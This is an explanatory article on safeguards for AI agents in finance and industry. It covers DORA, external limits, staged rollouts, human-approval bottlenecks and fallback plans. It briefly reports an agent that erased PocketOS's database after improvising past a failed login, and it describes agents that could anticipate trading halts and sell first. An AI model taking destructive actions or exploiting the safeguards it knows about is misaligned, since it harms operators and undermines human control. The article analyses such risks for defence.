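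In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. They must also assess whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, but they don't have to use more than one. European regulators can now directly inspect the 19 suppliers they named in November 2025 as critical to the whole financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has had similar rules since January 2025 for suppliers that its Treasury designates as critical third parties.

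Direct oversight makes sense because a single bank can't see how many other banks use the same cloud region. But the regulators oversee these suppliers to protect the financial system, and an outage at one also affects hospitals and airlines.

Operators who use AI in industrial control mostly have advice to rely on. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in systems that run physical equipment. The guidance, which is sensible but not binding, advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to keep language models out of those decisions, and to make sure equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails.

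### Which safeguards work on AI agents?

Existing safeguards carry over best to AI agents when they operate outside the agent, because they don't depend on its judgment. A trading halt blocks a language model's trades as surely as a person's. A storage service that keeps deleted data for a week protects the owner against deletions by an engineer, a faulty script or an agent like the one that erased PocketOS's database.

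Limits on speed and limits on authority protect against different accidents. A cap on orders per minute would have helped at Knight Capital but not at PocketOS, where a single command caused the damage. An access key with narrower permissions would have stopped that command. Both kinds of limit also have to be enforced, unlike the warnings that Citigroup's trader could dismiss without reading.

For an agent, the equivalent of a retry limit would be a rule that makes it stop and report after a failed attempt, such as the login problem at PocketOS. This would slow down some harmless work, but it would also remove one common way that agents end up improvising something harmful.

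Companies can introduce a new version of an AI model in stages, as CrowdStrike does with its updates. Staging won't protect them from a false headline, because agents running every version may read it in the same minute. Trading halts could also become less effective if agents understand them. An agent that knows the rules can work out that other traders may sell before the price reaches the limit that triggers a halt, and decide to sell first, which a program that ignores prices can't do.

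Human approval is the most popular safeguard, and it fails when people have more to approve than they can read. If 100 agents each propose ten actions an hour, they produce 1,000 actions for people to review. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 120 an hour, so the company needs nine reviewers. If one action in 200 is dangerous, each reviewer sees one about every 100 minutes and approves everything in between. Reed, Austria and colleagues warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that people in this position may stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the AI suggests.

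The company could instead let the agents take reversible actions alone and ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. If 2% of actions are irreversible, a single reviewer gets 20 requests an hour and has three minutes for each. This depends on the company classifying actions correctly, and it doesn't help in an emergency that lasts seconds, for which people can only set the limits beforehand.

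Someone also has to know what those limits should be. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer of a model may know how it tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and that the customers may never hear about the failures. They also argue that supervisors who examine problems only afterward can't manage the risks of autonomous AI, and that regulation has to become more active. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for something like a driving test for self-driving cars. A similar test for a general-purpose agent is harder to design, because nobody knows in advance every job it will get.

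If the limits fail, people need a way to carry on without the AI, and they need to have practiced it. Waymo's hotline for San Francisco's emergency services kept callers waiting when the city needed it most. An untested plan may also contain contradictions that nobody notices until they try to use it. In 2019, the main American exchanges prepared their first test of how to reopen the day after a 20% fall and discovered that they had planned to do it in different ways, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group. They agreed on a single procedure in March 2020, the same month that the market halted four times.
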